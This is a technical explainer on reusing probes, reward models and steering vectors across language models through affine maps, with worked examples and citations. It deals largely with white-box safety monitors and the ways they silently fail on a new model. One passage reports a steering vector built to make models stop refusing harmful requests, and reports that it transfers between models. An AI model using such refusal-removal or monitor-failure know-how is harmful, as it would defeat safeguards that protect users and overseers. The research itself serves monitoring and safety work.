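# Transferring learned reward models and probes between AI systems with different internal representations

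## What does it mean to reuse a probe or a reward model on another system?

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers as it computes its output. A probe is a small classifier that uses some of these internal numbers to estimate a property of the input or of the model's behaviour, such as whether a request is harmful or whether an answer will be correct. A reward model is a learned function that scores how good an output or a situation is, and developers use its scores to train other models and to choose between candidate answers. Developers usually fit both tools to the internal numbers of one network, and a different network, or a later version of the same one, may arrange its numbers differently. Transfer means using the tool on that other network anyway, either unchanged or after some correction. The network the tool was trained on is called the source model, and the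 network it is to be reused on is called the target model.

People reuse a probe or reward model mostly to avoid the work of building a new one. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, noted that each of four base models had at least two successors within months. Building a new probe for each successor means collecting labelled prompts, extracting activations and fitting the probe again. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, add that it also means choosing a layer and repeating the validation. They also suggest that a team could build a monitor on models and data it can access, then apply it to a model it cannot study freely. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report that Google DeepMind already uses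 probes to detect cyber-attack requests in user-facing versions of Gemini, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of having a language model check each request.

### The tools and the numbers they read

Current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), give each token a vector of numbers, and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the sum of a token's initial vector and everything the layers have added so far the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream through one matrix and adds its result back through another. The activation, or hidden state, h(x) is the vector that the network computes at a given layer for an input x. In Llama-3.1-8B, it has 4,096 numbers.

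A linear probe multiplies each of those numbers by a weight and adds an offset:

s(x) = w·h(x) + b

Tsatsos fits w and b by logistic regression on a few hundred labelled prompts, with h averaged over each prompt's last eight tokens. Only the part of the activation that lies along w affects the probe's score.

A reward model for language is typically a language model with its final layer replaced by a reward head. The head computes r(x) = w·h(x) + b, the same formula as the probe's, where x is now a prompt together with an answer. The training differs because developers usually fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers and adjust the whole network underneath the head. Moving the head alone onto another network is therefore very different from running the complete reward model beside that network.

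A value estimate predicts the total future reward that a policy (a rule for choosing actions) will collect from a state s:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here E is the average over possible outcomes, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. The estimate depends on the policy as well as the rewards, so an old value estimate can be wrong for a new agent that acts differently, even if both agents describe the world in the same way.

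Sparse autoencoders and steering vectors also work on activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) represents an activation h as a sum of learned feature directions, only a few of which are active at once. The feature strengths are z = ReLU(Eh + c), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and Dz + d rebuilds the activation from them. A steering vector v changes behaviour when it is added to the activation, giving h + av for a chosen strength a. A common way to compute v, also used in *One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026), is to take the mean activation over examples that show a behaviour, subtract the mean over examples that do not, and rescale the difference to length one. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) points out that probes and steering vectors need different rules to move between models, because a probe turns a hidden state into a score while a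 steering vector is a displacement of the hidden state.

### Why the coordinates are arbitrary

In a single layer of hidden units, each unit j forms a weighted sum of the inputs, adds an offset bⱼ, applies a nonlinear function σ, and sends the result on with outgoing weights aⱼ, so the layer computes Σ aⱼσ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ). *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) proves that renumbering the units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves this function unchanged, using only the fact that a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. With ReLU units, doubling a unit's incoming weights and offset and halving its outgoing weights also leaves the function unchanged. For deep networks, *Dynamic Neural Graph Encoding of Inference Processes in Deep Weight Space* (2026) writes the renumbering as a permutation matrix that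 reorders the rows of one layer's weights, and its transpose, which undoes the reordering in the next layer. The network's outputs stay the same, but a probe that relied on unit 17 now reads whichever unit has moved into that position.

The residual stream can be rotated as well as reordered. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues observed that rotating it, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved that this holds exactly in *SliceGPT*, a paper on compressing models. Let Q be a rotation, a matrix with QᵀQ = I, and replace h by Qh everywhere. Every matrix W that writes into the stream becomes QW, and every matrix W that reads from it becomes WQᵀ, which computes WQᵀQh = Wh, as before. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the rotation does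 not affect the nonlinear functions inside the layers, because the reading matrix cancels it before they act and the writing matrix restores it afterwards.

Many models normalise activations with RMSNorm, which rescales each activation by its length, and a rotation does not change that length. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out one direction, so Ashkboos and colleagues rewrite such models in an equivalent RMSNorm form before rotating. Learned scale factors on individual coordinates do not commute with a rotation either, as *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes, so one has to fold them into the next matrix first.

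The theorem holds up on a trained network. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) applied random rotations to a 200-million-parameter model whose normalisation they had made independent of the axes. The test loss, about 3.02, changed by much less than it varies between random seeds. They also found that some coordinates of trained models hold values far larger than the rest, probably because Adam, the usual training algorithm, rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. The coordinates of a trained model are therefore not random, but this is little help in transferring a probe, because it does not determine which axis carries which property in a second model.

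Suppose model A's activations have two coordinates. The first is 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, and the second is 1 for English and −1 for French. A probe with weights w = (1, 0) and bias b = 0 separates harmful from harmless requests perfectly. Model B is model A with its activations rotated by 90 degrees, so that (p, q) becomes (−q, p). Where A's next layer computes mp + nq with weights (m, n), B's next layer gets the same number with weights (−n, m), so the two models give identical outputs on every input.

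| Request | Activation in A | Probe in A | Activation in B | Same probe in B | Rotated probe in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, English | (1, 1) | 1 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 |
| Harmful, French | (1, −1) | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless, English | (−1, 1) | −1 | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 |
| Harmless, French | (−1, −1) | −1 | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 |

On B the unchanged probe has become a language detector. Of the four ways to pair a harmful request with a harmless one, it orders one pair correctly and one wrongly and ties on the other two, which is what a coin would achieve. Nothing about harm has gone missing from B, though. The rotated probe Qw = (0, 1) recovers every score. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, state the general rule: if an invertible map g turns the old activations into the new ones, the probe f has to become f∘g⁻¹, that is, undo g first and then apply f.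 (A turn of 180 degrees would be worse than 90, since it reverses every score.)

The usual measure of such a loss is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1 and guessing gives 0.5, so the unchanged probe falls from 1 on A to 0.5 on B. The same problem can go unnoticed in real models. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have activations of 4,096 numbers, so a probe for one will run on the other without an error. But as Bakker and Louizos point out, two residual streams of the same width can still use different bases, so their coordinates may not match.

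### Four situations

How much of this trouble arises depends on what the tool reads and on how the two systems are related.

Some tools read only text, or only the observations an agent receives. They run on any system whose output they can take in, regardless of its internal coordinates. Bakker and Louizos used one such tool, the safety classifier Llama-Guard-3-8B, to label the answers of six different models. A complete reward model that runs its own network over a prompt and an answer can be reused in the same way, though it may score answers incorrectly if they are unlike anything in its training data. Text may also contain less information than the activations do. On XSTest, a prompt set in which safe requests deliberately contain alarming words, the best text-only classifier that Tsatsos trained reached an AUROC of 0.728, while the probes reached 0.878 to 0.931.

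Other targets are versions of the source model, A, that have been trained further, for example to follow instructions or to imitate a stronger model's reasoning (distillation). Such a successor normally has the same width and layers as A, and its training starts from A's coordinates. A frozen probe, meaning one left unchanged after the update, may therefore work on the successor, but this has to be tested.

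A separately trained target model shares no starting point with the model the probe was trained on. The probe may have the wrong number of weights. For example, a probe with 4,096 weights can't be applied to a Qwen2.5-3B activation, which has 2,048 numbers. Even when the widths match, the axes generally don't correspond, so reusing the probe requires some way to connect the two spaces. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) fits a map between them using both models' activations for the same texts. Bakker and Louizos instead describe each model's activations relative to a common set of reference inputs.

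In the last situation, the two systems use different sets of states to describe the world. For example, one warehouse robot's states might be shelf numbers, while another's are positions in metres. A table of values for shelves can't be applied to positions without a state mapping, a function that assigns each state of one description to a state of the other. Such a mapping may not exist. If the first robot's reward penalised dropping glass and the second robot's states do not record what it is carrying, no state mapping can reproduce the penalty.

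### What counts as success

Most experiments report AUROC, which measures how well the transferred probe still ranks positive examples above negative ones. An AUROC means little here without a baseline, and the natural one is a native probe, trained directly on the target. A transferred score of 0.75 could be excellent for a property that is hard to read in the target, or poor for one that is easy to read. Bakker and Louizos found transfers that failed even though the target's activations still strongly encoded the property. They report the share of above-chance performance that the transferred probe keeps, so a native 0.90 and a transferred 0.80 give 0.30/0.40, or 75%. Near the top of the scale, a small drop in AUROC can also mean a much larger loss of separation between the two classes. Tsatsos converts AUROC into the distance between the classes, using the usual assumption of bell-shaped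 scores. By that conversion, a fall from 0.95 to 0.90 reduces the distance by about 22%.

A monitor also needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. The threshold, with the false positive and false negative rates it produces, is the monitor's operating point. AUROC measures only how well the scores rank examples, so it doesn't show whether the operating point has changed. Adding 2 to every score leaves the AUROC unchanged but may double the number of alarms. Tsatsos moved four probes unchanged to distilled successors and tested them on a set of benign but alarming prompts and truly toxic ones. Their AUROC shifted by between −0.015 and +0.042, but at the unchanged threshold the share of benign alarming prompts they flagged rose from 29–42% on the base models to 38–68% on the successors. The probes had transferred well as measured by ranking, yet an operator who kept the old threshold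 would have blocked many more legitimate users. Resetting the threshold requires examples from the target system, and resetting it well requires labelled ones, which reduces the savings from reuse.

How the score is used also matters. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on a probe's score. They let requests below the lower threshold through, treat those above the upper one as attacks, and send the rest to a language model, which handles less than a tenth of the traffic in their set-up. A transferred probe could rank requests as well as the original but score most of them between the thresholds, which would send most of the traffic to the expensive language model.

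Reward models are more exposed because people use them to pick the best of many options, so the result depends almost entirely on the highest scores. Suppose a transferred reward model orders 100 candidate answers perfectly, except that it puts the worst one on top. It gets 4,851 of the 4,950 pairs right, or 98%, but selects the worst answer every time. Value estimates have a similar problem. An agent compares the actions open to it at one moment, so an estimate that correctly tells good situations from hopeless ones is of little use if it can't tell which of the agent's two possible moves is better.

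## Why might two separately trained models be connected by a simple map?

If model B is a rotated copy of model A, reversing the rotation turns B's activations back into A's. Two models that started from different random weights aren't copies of each other, so it isn't obvious that any map connects their activations, let alone an affine map, which multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant vector. There are two main reasons to expect one. Models that make the same predictions through the same kind of output layer are limited in how their last activations can differ, and models trained on the same data may learn the same features.

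### Equal predictions imply a linear map at the last layer

A language model ends with an activation f(x) for the text x so far. It also has an output vector g(y) for every token y, and it gives y the probability

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied two models of this form with the same width d that give exactly the same probabilities on every input. They also assumed a diversity condition. In each model, there must be d pairs of tokens for which the differences between output vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. A vocabulary much larger than d makes this easy to satisfy.

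Under these assumptions, an invertible matrix turns one model's last activations into the other's. The proof is short. Dividing the probabilities of two tokens cancels the sum in the denominator, and taking the logarithm leaves

log [p(y₁ | x) / p(y₂ | x)] = (g(y₁) − g(y₂))·f(x)

Suppose both models make "cat" four times as likely as "dog" after some text. The left side is then log 4, about 1.39, in both. So A's activation has the same dot product with A's cat-minus-dog vector as B's activation has with B's. One such equation says little about the activation, but d independent ones determine it completely. Let the columns of G_A be the d difference vectors in A, and those of G_B the same differences in B. Then

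G_Aᵀ f_A(x) = G_Bᵀ f_B(x), and therefore f_B(x) = (G_Bᵀ)⁻¹ G_Aᵀ f_A(x)

The matrix in front of f_A(x) doesn't depend on x, so the same linear map works for every input. Every linear probe on A's last layer therefore has an exact counterpart on B's.

Real models never match exactly, so Roeder and colleagues also measured how close trained networks come. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds pairs of directions, one in each model, along which the activations correlate most strongly. The average correlation is 1 if the two sets of activations are linear transformations of each other. On a small artificial task that met all the assumptions, it reached its maximum during training. For image models, it rose with more data and with larger networks. Across four sizes of GPT-2, tested on about 2,000 sentences, correlations were much higher between the last layers than between earlier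 ones. This fits the theory, but the theorem as stated doesn't cover the GPT-2 comparison, because the four models have different widths and make different predictions.

### Where the theorem stops

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proved that two models can make nearly equal predictions, by the usual measure of Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, without their activations being nearly linearly related. KL divergence averages the difference in log probability over tokens, weighted by the probability the first model gives each token. If A gives a token a probability of one in a million and B gives it one in a billion, that token adds only about 0.000007 to the divergence, but it changes the log ratio in the proof above by 6.9. Differences on improbable tokens can therefore change the activations a great deal while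 hardly affecting KL divergence.

The counterexample starts from a model whose output vectors all have length ρ. A second model has the same output vectors but assigns them to different tokens, and its activations change to match, so the right token still gets the highest probability. As ρ grows, both models put nearly all their probability on the same tokens and the divergence shrinks, but their vectors remain arranged just as differently. In a simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 cut the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation stayed at or below 0.001.

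Nielsen and colleagues saw something similar in two classifiers they trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The test losses were almost identical, at 1.19 and 1.18, but trucks lay between cars and ships in one model and between cars and horses in the other, and the average canonical correlation was only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the theorem because the models had only two-dimensional activations, which forces the classes into a crowded arrangement. The divergence between the models was also about 1.1, so they agreed more in overall performance than in individual predictions.

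Nielsen and colleagues also defined a stricter distance that compares log probabilities without discounting improbable labels. If two models are within ε of each other by this distance, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2dε, where d is the number of values in each activation. The dissimilarity can't exceed 1, so the bound is only informative when ε is below 1/(2d), or about 0.00012 when d is 4,096. Even the small CIFAR-10 models were too far apart for the bound to be informative, but in the artificial experiments, wider networks were closer by this distance and had more similar representations.

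The theorem also doesn't cover middle layers, because it assumes that the output layer applies a linear map to f(x). Suppose a middle layer of A stores a quantity u, while the same layer of B stores u³ and B's later layers take the cube root. The two models give the same outputs, but no affine map turns u into u³. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, ruled out such cases by assuming that the later layers roughly preserve distances. If those layers stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, and the models' outputs agree, then the middle activations match up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error proportional to √(2L + L²). The match is exact when L is zero, but the square root is already 0.46 when L is 0.1, so the guarantee weakens quickly. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the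 condition is hard to test on real networks.

### Shared features in different spaces

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, gave a different argument, which does apply to middle layers. Their hypothesis is that an affine map approximately connects the activations of two models that share a tokenizer (the rule that splits text into tokens) and learned from the same data. They suppose that such models discover the same features of text, and that each input x activates some of them. Adding up the active feature directions gives a vector z(x) in a large space common to both models. Each model has room for only part of this space, so it keeps a linear projection of z:

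h_A(x) = P_A z(x) + b_A and h_B(x) = P_B z(x) + b_B

The map from A to B uses the pseudoinverse P_A⁺ to reconstruct z from A's activation as well as a linear rule can, then applies B's projection P_B. Its matrix is T = P_B P_A⁺, and its constant vector is b_B − T b_A.

The derivation assumes that both layers use the same features at the same strengths, and that A keeps whatever B uses. Suppose z records harmfulness, language and text length, but A keeps only harmfulness and language, while B keeps only harmfulness and length. A map from A to B can then carry over harmfulness but not length. The same problem arises when the source model is narrower. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 numbers and Gemma-2-9B's have 3,584, so the output of an affine map from the smaller model to the larger one can vary along at most 2,304 independent directions. Such a map may still work well if the larger model's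 activations mostly vary along fewer directions than that, or if the user only cares about one direction.

Bello and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence, and the first is weak. They took sparse autoencoders for these two Gemma models, each with 16,384 feature directions, and used least squares to predict the smaller model's directions from the larger model's. The remaining error had a norm of about 114, which they call small because random matrices gave much larger errors. But if every feature direction has length one, as is common in sparse autoencoders, the smaller model's matrix has a norm of 128, and fitting it with 3,584 unrelated predictors would leave an error of about 113. On that assumption, the result is no better than chance, and the random matrices probably did worse only because their entries were larger. Separately trained autoencoders also number their features independently,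 so there was little reason for row 17 of one matrix to correspond to row 17 of the other.

The steering experiments are more convincing. Bello and colleagues fitted an affine map between the two Gemma models on general text, adding chat data for the instruction-tuned versions. They then used 128 harmless and 128 harmful prompts to compute a steering vector that makes a model stop refusing harmful requests, and mapped this vector into the other model. GPT-4.1 rated the answers at each steering strength. The mapped vector had about the same effect as one computed directly in the target model, whether it came from the smaller or the larger model. But each point averaged only 15 answers, so this test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

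They also steered the 9B model on a set of multiple-choice tasks, once with its own vectors and once with vectors from the 2B model, and measured how strongly it preferred one answer over the other. The two sets of preferences correlated highly on most tasks. Some of this correlation is expected because the same model answered the same questions both times, and at a steering strength of zero it would be perfect. They also report a low average difference between the two sets of preferences, but at small strengths the difference would be low even if the 2B model's vectors had a different effect from the 9B model's own.

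All of these tests used models from one family with one tokenizer. Bello and colleagues mention that concurrent work by Oozeer and colleagues had mixed or negative results with affine maps. The evidence from Bello and colleagues makes the hypothesis plausible for related models, but they tested only a few directions, and a map can transfer those well while losing others.

### Measuring similarity with CKA

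Researchers have also looked for common structure without fitting a map at all. A widely used score is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019. Run n inputs through both models and let K_A be the n × n table whose entries are the dot products between A's activations for each pair of inputs. K_B is the same table for B. The tables have the same size even if the models have different widths. Centring them gives K̄ = CKC, where C = I − 11ᵀ/n, which has the same effect as subtracting the average activation first. The score is

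CKA(A, B) = ⟨K̄_A, K̄_B⟩ / (‖K̄_A‖ ‖K̄_B‖)

where ⟨·,·⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds them up, and ‖K‖ = √⟨K, K⟩. The score ranges from 0 to 1. Rotating a model's activations or rescaling them all by the same factor doesn't change it.

The uncorrected score is too high when the number of inputs, n, is small relative to the width, d. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated activations are almost at right angles to each other, so each table has large entries on its diagonal, which compares each input with itself, and small ones elsewhere. The diagonals therefore agree even when two models have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that this chance level grows in proportion to d/n. For independent random activations with equal variance in every direction, it is roughly d/(n + d), which comes to 0.8 for a width of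 4,096 and 1,024 inputs. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which lowers the figure. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so the highest score rises with depth even when all the scores are noise.

Gröger and colleagues correct both problems by shuffling. They randomly re-pair the inputs of the two models, using the same shuffle for every layer, and record the highest score across layers. Repeating this many times gives a threshold τ that unrelated pairings exceed only about 5% of the time. If the raw score s is above τ, the calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ). Otherwise it is zero. For example, a raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

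### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The correction matters because of the influential Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as networks become more capable, they converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even if they have different training objectives and learn from different kinds of data, such as images and text. *Reality and Practice* accepts the observed convergence, but argues that the end point in Huh and colleagues' analysis is a statistic of how often things occur together in the data. On that reading, models trained on very different data would have less reason to converge.

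Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with captions. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, which measures how many of the ten inputs closest to each input are the same in both models, kept a correlation of about 0.85. Its chance level is only about 1% here and doesn't depend on the models' width. The distances to those neighbours did not match between models. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that capable models converge on which inputs are close to which.

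Two replies followed within the year. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected that nearest-neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways, because nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two differences, they linked all the inputs in each model into a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network that connects them, and counted the links that two models' trees share. This global measure also rose with capability after calibration. When they required the lengths of the links to match as well, the agreement weakened and the trend flattened, and the same happened with nearest neighbours. They concluded that models converge on relations between inputs much more than on distances, both locally and globally.

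Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, doubt that the minimum spanning tree adds much, because it always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and such links made up about 88% of those that the vision and language models shared. They also question the calibration. The chance level of the highest score across layers depends on how many directions a model's activations occupy, so calibration can lower some models' scores more than others'. For the LLaMA-1 models, it turned an upward trend in CKA (0.68) into a downward one (−0.85), and Shi and colleagues could predict this drop from each model's activations alone. The trend with language-model size kept its sign when they instead calibrated CKA at a fixed layer, either the middle or the last, and prepared the activations as Huh and colleagues had. Agreement on neighbours therefore still holds after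 recalibration, but whether the whole geometry converges is an open question.

### Why a similarity score cannot vouch for a probe

Even a perfect CKA score doesn't provide a way to transfer a probe. The two models in the earlier rotation example have a CKA of exactly 1, yet the unchanged harm probe fails on the rotated model. Transferring the probe requires knowing the rotation, which CKA doesn't provide.

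Two models can also have a high CKA even if one lacks the property a probe detects, because CKA gives most weight to the directions along which activations vary most. Suppose A's activations have one coordinate that is 10 or −10 depending on the topic, and another that is 1 or −1 depending on whether the request is harmful. B has the same topic coordinate, but its second coordinate is 1 or −1 depending on whether the text is long or short. If the three properties are unrelated, the CKA between A and B is 0.9999. But B's activations contain no information about harm, so no map can make A's harm probe work on B.

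A low CKA score can also mislead, because a simple map may still connect the two models exactly. Suppose A has 100 unrelated coordinates with equal variance, and B is identical except that one coordinate is 100 times larger. Their CKA is about 0.10, but dividing that coordinate by 100 turns B's activations into A's exactly, so every probe transfers without loss. Since an affine map can change distances by any amount, the disputed evidence about whether models agree on distances doesn't settle whether such a map exists. Neither does agreement on neighbours, since a nonlinear distortion can leave every input's neighbours the same.

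Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is unaffected by invertible linear changes, but its results are usually averaged over many directions, and a probe uses only one. To find out whether that direction has a counterpart in the target model, one has to fit the map and test the transferred probe on labelled examples from that model.

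## How is a map between two models fitted, and how is a probe carried through it?

An affine map converts the target model's activations into the source model's coordinates, so a probe trained on the source model can score them. The source model only has to run while the map is being fitted.

### Stitching

The idea comes from computer vision. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, joined the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another through a fitted linear layer, which they called a stitching layer. The later layers came from AlexNet, which mislabelled 43% of the test images on its own. When the two networks were connected directly, the error exceeded 99%. With a stitching layer after the fourth of AlexNet's five convolutional layers, the error was 46% if the early layers came from a network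 trained on the same images, and 54% if they came from one trained on photographs of places. With the stitching layer after the fifth, the errors were 50% and 65%.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, defined a stitching penalty, which is the loss of the best stitched network minus the loss of the network that supplies the later layers. They allowed only simple stitching layers, such as linear ones, because a powerful layer could learn the task by itself. To check that their stitching layers were simple enough, they stitched an untrained network to a trained one and found a high penalty, especially in later layers. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights could be stitched at any layer with at most about 3 percentage points of extra error on CIFAR-10. These results leave open whether a low penalty also shows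 that two networks represent the same things.

Both teams trained their stitching layers on labelled images to reduce classification errors. People who transfer probes usually train the map on unlabelled text to reproduce activations, because a major reason to transfer a probe is to avoid labelling new data.

### Fitting the map

The probe determines the source layer, because its weights only make sense there, so one has to choose a matching target layer. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, compared one layer of the first model with every layer of the second, using canonical correlation after discarding directions with little variance, and chose the layer with the highest score. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* uses the same relative depth in every model, about 0.44, which is layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B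 and layer 21 of 48 in Gemma-3-12B.

In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) wanted one model's output layer to produce text from another model's activations. They used final activations and found that linear alignment fails almost entirely in early and middle layers. But a middle layer that is useless for this purpose may still be good enough for a probe, because an output layer has a vector for every token in the vocabulary and so depends on far more directions than a probe does.

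The next step is to run both models on the same texts and record their activations. The texts are usually ordinary prose without labels for the property the probe detects. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* uses 6,400 sentences from Wikipedia, each once in full and once cut in half, and takes one pair of activations from the end of each text. Chen and colleagues take a pair at every ordinary token in 180,000 samples of web text.

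Models with different tokenizers split the same text at different points, so it isn't obvious which of their activations to pair. Pairing only the activations at the last token avoids the problem, because both models have processed the whole text by then, but it gives only one pair per text. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) gets more pairs by matching windows of tokens. If one model has a single token for "1989" and the other has "198" followed by "9", the algorithm widens the second window until both contain the same characters. It then keeps only the activation at the end of each window, in this case those for "1989" and "9". A language model's activation at a token depends only on the text up to that point, so both activations in a pair depend on the same text. The algorithm aligned 992 of 1,000 texts for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. *SharedSAE*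 (2026) extends it to four models at once and completely aligned 11,496 of 11,505 pieces of text, with about 348 usable positions in each piece of roughly 370 tokens.

Gorbett and Jana use a looser rule. They pair each token with the other model's first token that ends at the same character or later. This could pair "198" with "1989", even though the second model has already read the final digit.

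With the pairs collected, ridge regression finds the matrix M and the constant vector c that minimise

Σ ‖h_A(x) − M h_B(x) − c‖² + α‖M‖²

where the sum runs over the paired activations and ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. The penalty α is needed because M is so large. For two models of width 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries, and each coordinate of A gets its own 4,096 weights and a constant. Without a penalty, the map could therefore reproduce up to 4,097 pairs perfectly and still be useless on the next one. Lenc and Vedaldi saw this when they used plain least squares to fit about a million coefficients to 1,000 images. It overfitted badly, and ridge regression did much better. There is an exact solution,

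M = C_AB (C_BB + αI)⁻¹ and c = m_A − M m_B

where m_A and m_B are the average activations, C_AB is the sum of (h_A − m_A)(h_B − m_B)ᵀ over all pairs, and C_BB is the same sum with B's activations in both places. One tries several values of α and keeps the one that works best on texts left out of the fit.

Orthogonal Procrustes is a stricter alternative that allows only rotations and reflections. It takes the singular value decomposition C_AB = USVᵀ and uses Q = UVᵀ as the matrix. If the two widths differ, Q places the narrower space inside the wider one without changing lengths, or projects the wider one down. Q has less freedom to overfit than a general matrix, but it can't correct for a direction that one model stretches and the other doesn't.

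The last step is to test the map on held-out text, usually by measuring R², the share of the variance in A's activations that the map explains. The maps in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* reached 0.48 to 0.70 on new Wikipedia sentences, but only 0.13 to 0.47 on the question-and-answer texts and reviews that the probes had to classify. Testing only on neutral text would have greatly overstated how well the maps worked on the texts the probes were used for.

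### The probe law and the steering law

Suppose for now that the map is exact, so that h_A = M h_B + c. Putting this into the source probe gives

w·h_A + b = w·(M h_B + c) + b = (Mᵀw)·h_B + (w·c + b)

The carried probe therefore has weights Mᵀw and offset w·c + b, which is the probe law. The map it uses runs from the target to the source, opposite to the direction in which the probe moves. Once the new weights are computed, running the carried probe takes no more compute than running a native one. If the source probe standardises activations before scoring them, as in Tsatsos, that step is part of the probe, and one has to fold it into w and b before applying the probe law.

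A steering vector v is a displacement of A's activation, so it needs the map from source to target, h_B = N h_A + k. Adding v to A's activation changes the mapped activation by

N(h_A + v) + k − (N h_A + k) = Nv

The constant k cancels, and the carried steering vector is Nv, which is the steering law. Chen and colleagues used both laws. Lenc and Vedaldi had already noted a version of the probe law when they corrected a classifier of cat and dog faces for rotated images. They could either map the image features and then apply the classifier, or apply the map's transpose to the classifier.

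A small example shows the difference. Let h_A = M h_B + c, with

M = [[0, 2], [1, 0]] and c = (1, 0)

so that the map turns (p, q) into (2q + 1, p). The source probe has weights w = (3, −1) and offset −2. By the probe law, the carried weights are Mᵀw = (−1, 6) and the carried offset is 3·1 − 1·0 − 2 = 1. At h_B = (1, 1), the source activation is (3, 1). The source probe gives 9 − 1 − 2 = 6, and the carried probe gives −1 + 6 + 1 = 6.

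The forward map, from A to B, uses the inverse of M, which turns (u, v) into (v, u/2). Applying this inverse to w gives (−1, 1.5), which points in a different direction from the correct weights, (−1, 6). Using the wrong weights can reverse a ranking. The source probe and the correctly carried probe both score the input with h_B = (3, 1) at 4 and the input with h_B = (0, 0) at 1, but the weights (−1, 1.5) put the first input 1.5 below the second. If (3, −1) were a steering vector, though, (−1, 1.5) would be correct, since M turns a displacement of (−1, 1.5) in B into (3, −1) in A.

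The offset matters too. With the correct weights but the old offset of −2, the input at (0, 0) would score −2 instead of 1 and fall below a threshold of zero. AUROC wouldn't reveal this mistake.

In real models, using the wrong law can make a carried probe nearly useless or do little harm, depending on the target model. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* reports that probes carried into Gemma-3-12B by the probe law kept 86–91% of the native probe's above-chance AUROC, while the same probes carried by the steering law kept between −10% and 17%, which is close to guessing. For probes carried into the Llama and Qwen models, the wrong law still kept 62–87%, compared with 81–91% for the right one, so a developer might never notice the mistake.

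The two laws agree when the map is orthogonal. If a rotation Q turns A's activations into B's, then Qᵀ turns B's into A's. The probe law gives (Qᵀ)ᵀw = Qw, and the steering law also gives Qw, which is why rotating the harm probe was enough in the earlier rotated-model example. Scaling all activations by the same factor changes the lengths of the two vectors but not their directions. The laws can give different directions when the map stretches some directions more than others, as M does above by doubling one coordinate.

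To carry a probe, one should fit the map from target to source directly rather than invert the forward map. If the models have different widths, the forward matrix has no inverse. If the widths match but the fit is imperfect, inverting gives a different answer from fitting directly. Suppose each model has a single coordinate with variance 1, and the two coordinates have a correlation of 0.5. Least squares gives a slope of 0.5 in both directions, but inverting the forward slope gives 2.

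When M is fitted by ridge regression, its formula implies that Mᵀw equals the weights found by using ridge regression, with the same penalty, to predict the score w·h_A from B's activations. Carrying a probe through a ridge map is therefore the same as training a new probe on the target model to predict the old probe's scores on unlabelled text. Someone who needs only one probe can fit its 4,096 weights and offset instead of the 16.8 million entries of the full map. The full map is more useful when there will be many probes to carry, or when the probes haven't been chosen yet.

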